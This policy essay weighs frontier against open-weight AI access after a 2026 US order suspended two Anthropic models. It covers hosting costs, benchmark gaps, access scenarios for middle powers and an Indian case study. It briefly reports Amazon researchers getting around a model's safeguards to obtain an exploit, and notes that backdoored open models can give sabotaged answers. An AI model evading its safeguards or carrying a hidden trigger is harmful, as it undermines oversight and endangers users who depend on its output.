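In June the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two best models. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No government can do that to users with the hardware to run their own copy of an open model such as Kimi K3, because nobody can recall published weights. But most users of large open models rely on hosts, and a government can order a host to stop.

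The hardware needed to run these models is expensive and often slow. Muse Spark Open can run on two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Its 816 billion parameters fit if each takes one byte. K3's files total 1.56 terabytes and would need at least four such computers.

The computer must read 42 billion parameters, or about 42 gigabytes, to produce each token. At 1.2 terabytes a second, that allows at most about 29 tokens a second for a single job if the two machines take turns. In 24 hours they would produce about 2.5 million tokens, which would cost about $25 at Moonshot's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Someone who buys these machines to run one job at a time therefore pays mainly for privacy and control. A large organisation can use its hardware more efficiently, but Daily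 Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026) notes that it also needs staff to manage updates, security and performance.

A downloaded model doesn't get worse, but better ones overtake it. Amazon's tests of Ergo included other models, and the results for three of them show how much being overtaken matters for different kinds of work. GLM-5.3 came out in August, Claude Opus 5.5 in September and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

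| Test | GLM-5.3 (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 87 | 89 | 91 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 70 | 78 | 71 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 44 | 59 | 85 |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 10 | 13 | 60 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 6 | 36 | 61 |

A firm that downloaded GLM-5.3 in August and kept it would have lost little by December on the professional tasks, although the scores there are so close that the test may be too easy. On the scientific tasks, its copy would have fallen far behind even the best open model. A copy also quickly becomes less useful for finding security flaws, because defenders fix the ones it can find.

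Some owners like that their copy doesn't change, because they decide when to switch models and repeat their testing, as Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* notes. They can also train the copy further, as Bridgewater did, and give it current documents to make up for what it doesn't know about recent events, though both take work.

If every developer stopped releasing open models, makers of closed models would still have to compete with the open ones already released, so prices for jobs those models do well would probably stay low. Closed makers would have more freedom to charge for newer abilities. At the recent pace of progress on Epoch's index, an 8-point gap between open and closed models would grow to about 22 points after a year, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

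## How far open models reduce the need for frontier access

Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it, whatever its developer or a government later decides. But the best models can't be downloaded, and in June 2026 their customers learned that they could lose access quickly.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. That Friday, Anthropic received an order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic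 couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive told officials about this, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding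 down, but if its tests are right, the government took a closed model off the market for something an open one could already do.

The models came back in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Everyone | Selected security partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US institutions |
| 1 July | Everyone | Approved partners, with talks continuing about others |

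The approval of 26 June covered more than 100 American institutions, according to 9to5Mac. It included their foreign employees, but foreign organisations had to wait. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable returned with a stricter filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops more harmless coding requests than before and sends them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to let US officials test future models earlier if they advance the frontier in areas that matter to national security. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

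The legal basis for the order is disputed. Export controls traditionally govern things that cross a border, and Claude's weights never left the United States. Reddie explains that the order seems to treat a foreigner's use of the model as an export, even when the foreigner is in California, and he doubts that existing law clearly supports this. Open-weight models have so far not been subject to such controls because nobody can control their spread after publication.

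In early testing, the payments company Stripe used Fable to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months by hand, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A company that had planned a similar job for 13 June and waited for Fable to return would have finished less than three weeks late, but still more than a month sooner than by hand.

A company racing a competitor had more to lose, but in June the competitor had lost Fable too, only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm note, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. A developer that has them could obey the next order by cutting off only foreigners, so American firms would keep a model that their foreign rivals lost.

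### Access, assurance and control

On 11 June, a bank in Seoul could pay to use Fable, but it had no assurance of continued access, because nothing obliged anyone to keep the model running for it. If the bank had also downloaded Kimi K2.7 onto its own computers, it would have controlled that copy, but Kimi K2.7 was weaker than Fable.

A contract can give a customer some protection against being cut off by the company that signs it, but not by that company's government. Companies also cut customers off for their own reasons. Tunguz reports in *The Great Segmentation* that OpenAI ended the coding tool Cursor's API access on 12 November, after SpaceX bought Cursor, and that OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract.

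*What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) gives two military examples. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service there, and Ukraine couldn't compel him to. In 2026, the imaging company Planet Labs withheld satellite pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request.

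*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay that argues for national AI models, points out that AI customers already get different speeds and token limits. A government could therefore slow a foreign country's access to AI without cutting it off, which would be harder to prove than a full cutoff.

Frontier access means dependable use of the most capable models. Users need assurance that they can keep using these models, but they don't need to control them. Control is one way to get that assurance, and for the best models it is by far the most expensive.

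### The argument that open models are enough

Chinese developers made the most of Anthropic's trouble. Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 and declared that frontier intelligence "should not belong to only a few people". Its shares rose by more than 30% on Monday 15 June, according to Fortune (2026). The idea behind the slogan is that people with good open models don't need frontier access. For any particular user and job, that conclusion rests on five premises:

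1. The lag between open and closed models stays short.
2. A model that far behind is good enough for the job.
3. Developers keep releasing strong open models.
4. The user has the computing to run them.
5. It does the user no harm if rivals have something better.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each independently had an 85% chance, the chance of all five being true would be about 44%. The real chance is probably somewhat higher, because a short lag and continued releases tend to go together.

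Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *Cut Off* in May 2026 that developers close behind the frontier depend partly on distillation, which requires nearly unrestricted use of the best models. He expects leading companies to check customers more strictly because they can't let others copy their research within six months, and he expects their lead to grow as a result.

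Any estimate of how far open models reduce the need for frontier access is a guess, but many users don't need open models to stay close behind the frontier. An office that translates letters already has a model that does it well, and its copy won't get worse if the frontier moves two years ahead. The length of the lag matters to users whose needs keep rising, such as software companies and anyone facing attackers who keep getting better tools.

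*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that near-frontier models are good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, from manufacturing to health care, with exceptions in some military fields. By the buyer's rule, that is right when the stakes are low or the models' success rates are close.

Open models don't replace frontier models for long jobs. In Amazon's private tests of very long software tasks, the best open model fell far short of Claude Opus 5.5. People who think open models are good enough reply that approvals and habits hold most organisations back, so a better model wouldn't help them much. That is true of a planning department but not of a software company, whose tests can check an answer in minutes.

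*Against Comparative Advantage* doubts that developers will keep releasing open models, because frontier models are expensive to develop. Some releases already come with conditions. According to Tunguz, Z.ai requires hosts with $10 billion of revenue to go through a review before they can offer its strongest model. However, 235 companies signed a July letter supporting American open weights, which Microsoft organised and OpenAI later joined (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Signing a letter takes little effort, but Amazon and Meta have since published models.

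Even if the releases continue, their use may be limited because the best open models are Chinese. The same essay argues that governments most need the best AI in the areas where relying on China is riskiest. One worry is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, which researchers still can't reliably detect. Running the model on an isolated computer stops it from sending data out, but not from giving sabotaged answers. So a Chinese model is easier to accept for work that people check than for work it does unsupervised.

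Replacing a frontier model with an open one requires computing power to run it, and the United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to ECFR's *Capability club*. Building more capacity at home doesn't end a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Japan's Noetra project plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Domestic data centres can also be attacked. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, according to Gupta.

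Chips that are already installed keep working when the US refuses a licence for more. A country can also stockpile last-generation capability by storing model weights and spare chips, and Brookings recommends holding both. Leicht's claim that no country can stockpile AI capability is true only of the frontier.

A government can also cheaply rent computing to run an open model for its officials. If 100,000 officials each put 100,000 tokens through a model every working day, nearly all of them input, they would use 10 billion tokens a day. At Moonshot's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro, that is about $20,000 a day, or $5 million a year. But few countries could supply a whole economy from their own data centres.

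The case for relying on open models assumes that rivals don't matter, and this is the assumption that fails most often. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht describes three contests that a country could lose with second-best AI. Its companies compete with foreign ones, and he expects AI to shrink the other advantages that protect them. Its officials have to deal with regulatory filings and legal challenges that other people write with AI. Its defenders face attackers with near-frontier tools.

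*Against Comparative Advantage* makes the narrower and, I think, more accurate claim that frontier AI is needed only where a small gap creates an opening for an enemy or an advantage that grows over time, such as in national security and markets where the winner takes most of the business. A hospital that uses an open model to write up consultations loses nothing when a hospital abroad uses a better one.

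The table applies the three premises that depend on the user.

| Use | Good enough? | Enough computing? | Unharmed by better-equipped rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating and summarising public documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing up medical consultations | Yes, if staff check the notes | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting tax returns | Yes, after training on past cases | Yes | Mostly |
| Scientific research | For some tasks | Sometimes | Depends on who publishes or patents first |
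| Selling software abroad | For short jobs | Usually | No |
| Finding security flaws before attackers do | No | Usually | No |

Only the first three rows pass. A short lag and new releases hardly matter for those, because the copies people already have are good enough. These rows probably cover most of what a typical office does with AI, but not most of what worries governments about it.

### Four possible worlds

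Governments have to choose before they know how the technology will develop. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, is about countries such as Japan, France or Brazil, which have resources of their own but can't match the United States or China in AI. It organises the uncertainty around two variables, the speed of frontier progress and the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives.

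The essay calls the combination of fast progress and a large gap Chokepoint World. One company or a few have systems that others can't copy, American chip controls hold, and Washington has the means and motive to restrict the best models. The names of the other three worlds suggest how they match the remaining combinations. Transform or Die fits fast progress with a small gap, where everyone can get powerful AI and countries that reorganise slowly lose out to faster ones. Tiered Access fits slow progress with a large gap, where a country's place on the list of approved customers matters for years. Adopt for Advantage fits slow progress with a small gap, where the gains go to whoever puts ordinary models to good use.

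Winter-Levy notes that the two variables aren't fully independent. When the leaders improve faster, the same lag in months means a larger capability gap, so faster progress pushes the world towards Chokepoint World unless open developers shorten their lag.

The gap between the most capable models and the alternatives would widen if action against distillation worked, if chip rules slowed Chinese developers, or if those developers decided to sell their best models instead of publishing them. A strong open release would narrow it, as would a price war among closed models, since the essay counts cheap closed models among the alternatives. Progress could slow if chips ran short or AI research stopped speeding up. The gap also affects policy, because restricting a model makes little sense when a free one can do the same things, and much more sense when no other model comes close.

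The gap a country faces differs by type of work, although the essay treats it as a single property of the technology. At the end of 2026, progress is fast, and the gap is small for routine office work but large for long software projects and the hardest kinds of hacking. A government's tax office can therefore be in the Transform or Die scenario while its cyber agency is close to Chokepoint World.

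For governments that can't tell whether AI's value will stay with the most capable models or spread to cheaper and open ones, Winter-Levy recommends finding something the AI industry needs and few others can supply. This helps in almost every scenario, and helps most in the dangerous ones. Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s is the example to follow.

### Ways to secure access

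Leicht argues that countries without a frontier developer should import frontier AI on better terms. An ordinary customer can't enforce much against a young company that keeps changing its prices and products, so he wants governments to sign framework agreements that cover their own use and set conditions for their firms. He recommends different protections against three risks. If a supplier raises prices, customers should have software that can switch to another supplier. If it rations its computing in favour of other uses, they should be able to draw on data centres in several places. If it cuts a country off, that country should have secure domestic computing for the most sensitive work, plus an allied developer somewhat behind the frontier.

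In February, Leicht considered a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility. Four months later, Washington imposed one for 19 days. By then he had already proposed a stronger form of assurance, in which a country offers American companies cheap electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. If the companies broke the deal, the country could cut off their power. If the US government forced them to break it, they would lobby against their own government to protect their investment. Forethought likes this idea and also suggests using so much frontier AI that cutting the country off becomes expensive, and buying shares in the companies that make it.

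The data centre deal protects against a long cut-off better than a short one, because Anthropic had to obey the June order at once and negotiations took weeks. The deal's leverage also fades as the data centre's chips age, unless the company keeps investing. Buying a small stake wouldn't keep a model switched on, but it would bring in part of the profit if frontier companies end up keeping most of the value.

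Commercial pressure is the best reason to expect that access will stay open without such deals. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted by Willison (2026), points out that companies recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. He also argues that the huge American investment in data centres assumes customers worldwide. A government that kept the best models at home would hurt its own industry. That didn't prevent the June order, but it may help explain why the order lasted only 19 days.

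Garicano and Saa-Requejo, who think better models add little for most organisations, propose that middle powers fund a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier to keep the market competitive. They see it as insurance against someone rationing frontier access or using it as a weapon, and against one provider locking in its customers. One of their readers objected that if models are becoming a commodity, Europe has no reason to pay to compete.

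The shared model would mostly sit unused while Chinese and American companies give away better ones, but it could still be worth buying as insurance, depending on its price and the chance of needing it. If it cost $5 billion a year, and the members' firms would pay $40 billion a year more for AI once other open releases stopped, it would pay for itself if the yearly chance of those releases stopping was above one in eight. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leicht doubted that Washington would accept a free model only four months behind those of its own companies, because they would have so little time to earn their money back.

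*Against Comparative Advantage* defends national models on similar grounds, as an "always-on fallback" for when a country has lost most of its access. Its historical example is South Korea's steel industry. In 1969 the World Bank advised against creating one because the country had no iron ore and its best nearby market, Japan, already had the world's most efficient producer, Nippon Steel. South Korea went ahead, and by 1985 its company POSCO had lower costs than Nippon Steel.

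The comparison with POSCO is weaker than it sounds. POSCO could catch up because a good steel mill stayed good for years, whereas a model that matches the frontier is out of date within months. The essay itself doesn't expect national models to reach the frontier. A better argument for them is that even an unused fallback improves a country's bargaining position. South Korea has gone further than most countries. According to Brookings, South Korea produced eight of the models that Epoch AI lists as notable in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

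The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) advises governments not to build national models from scratch, because these models would fall behind the frontier within months and still run on foreign chips. It recommends that governments instead pay for the skilled people, good data and shared tools needed to adapt any open model. Ukraine did this when it based its national language model on Google's open Gemma. Leicht worries that governments with national models will push their own officials and firms to use a weak product to protect its maker. He gives the example of French civil servants, who he says waste the start of every meeting on a home-grown substitute for Zoom.

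Brookings argues that countries need enough capacity, choice and ability to switch to keep dependence from turning into subordination. It sees their best opening in robots and industrial AI for hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care who controls the system. It also thinks governments underuse their spending. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1% of that to European systems would create €20 billion of demand, twice the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI data centres.

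*Digital swing states*, an opinion article in Hindustan Times, suggests that a group of middle powers could use open-weight models as a bargaining chip by threatening to switch to them if the United States restricted access to frontier models. The threat is believable for document work, where they would lose little by switching. It is much weaker for cyber defence or long software projects, where they need frontier access more and switching would clearly hurt them.

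### Taxes, software and cyber defence in India

India has no frontier developer, but it has a large tax administration, a software industry that sells worldwide, and many systems to defend. The figures in this example are illustrative.

India could rely on an open model to review tax returns. Reading 50 million returns of 4,000 tokens each would take 200 billion tokens, which cost about $400,000 with Kimi K3.1 Pro and $1.6 million with Claude Fable 5.2. Both sums are tiny compared with the cost of the officers who follow up the results, so the choice should depend on confidentiality and continuity rather than price. Running a model on the tax department's own computers would keep the returns in the country and prevent the US government from cutting off access during filing season. The department could train the model on past cases, much as Bridgewater trained its model on its investors' judgments.

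Leicht's worry about officials facing better-equipped opponents applies to a small part of this work. Large companies with the best models could produce more complicated tax arrangements and more appeals. The department could buy frontier access for those few cases and go back to the open model if it lost that access.

Frontier models are harder to replace with open ones in software exports. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest software company, is giving Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries, according to Anthropic. TCS might want the best model to stay competitive on price. Suppose a foreign bank wants its old software modernised, a job that would take 10,000 hours by hand. Indian programmers cost $30 an hour and American ones $100. A frontier model costs $20,000 for the job and leaves 500 hours of human work, while an open model costs $5,000 and leaves 3,000 hours.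 The job would then cost $95,000 with Indian programmers and the open model, but $70,000 with American programmers and the frontier model.

| Firm and method | Cost of the job |
|---|---|
| American firm, by hand | $1,000,000 |
| Indian firm, by hand | $300,000 |
| Indian firm, open model | $95,000 |
| American firm, frontier model | $70,000 |
| Indian firm, frontier model | $35,000 |

The open model cuts the Indian firm's cost by more than two-thirds, but the firm still loses the contract. Its cheaper labour used to give it an advantage, which shrinks as the model does more of the work. The open model would be competitive only if it left fewer than about 2,170 hours of human work.

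The firm should still keep an open model ready. If it had won the contract at $70,000 and then lost its frontier access for good, finishing with the open model would cost up to $95,000, a loss of up to $25,000. Finishing by hand could cost $300,000. The firm should also build its tools so it can switch between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although the June restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that one government can limit several suppliers at once. The Indian government, unlike the firm, can ask for a guarantee that Indian customers get the same models as American ones on the same day, and offer sites and power for data centres in return.

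In cyber defence, a model's value depends on what models the attackers have, so India would want the best one early. Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the June order, according to Winter-Levy, so even being a partner country offered little assurance.

A defender mainly needs the repaired software, and can often get it without the model. When a company with access to Mythos finds a flaw in a widely used operating system and the maker fixes it, Indian users who install the update are safe too. India needs its own access only for software that few others run, such as its tax portal and payment systems. For everything else, it needs people to install updates quickly. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger working together.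 If they share what they find, one member's access could benefit the others.

The Indian government could ask an approved company to use a frontier model to search for flaws in software that only India runs. That would expose the code and its flaws to foreigners. Leicht suspects that the US National Security Agency would like to know which flaws a new model can find before anyone fixes them. India might accept that risk for a public website but not for military networks, where running an open model on its own machines may be the better choice, even though it would find fewer flaws.
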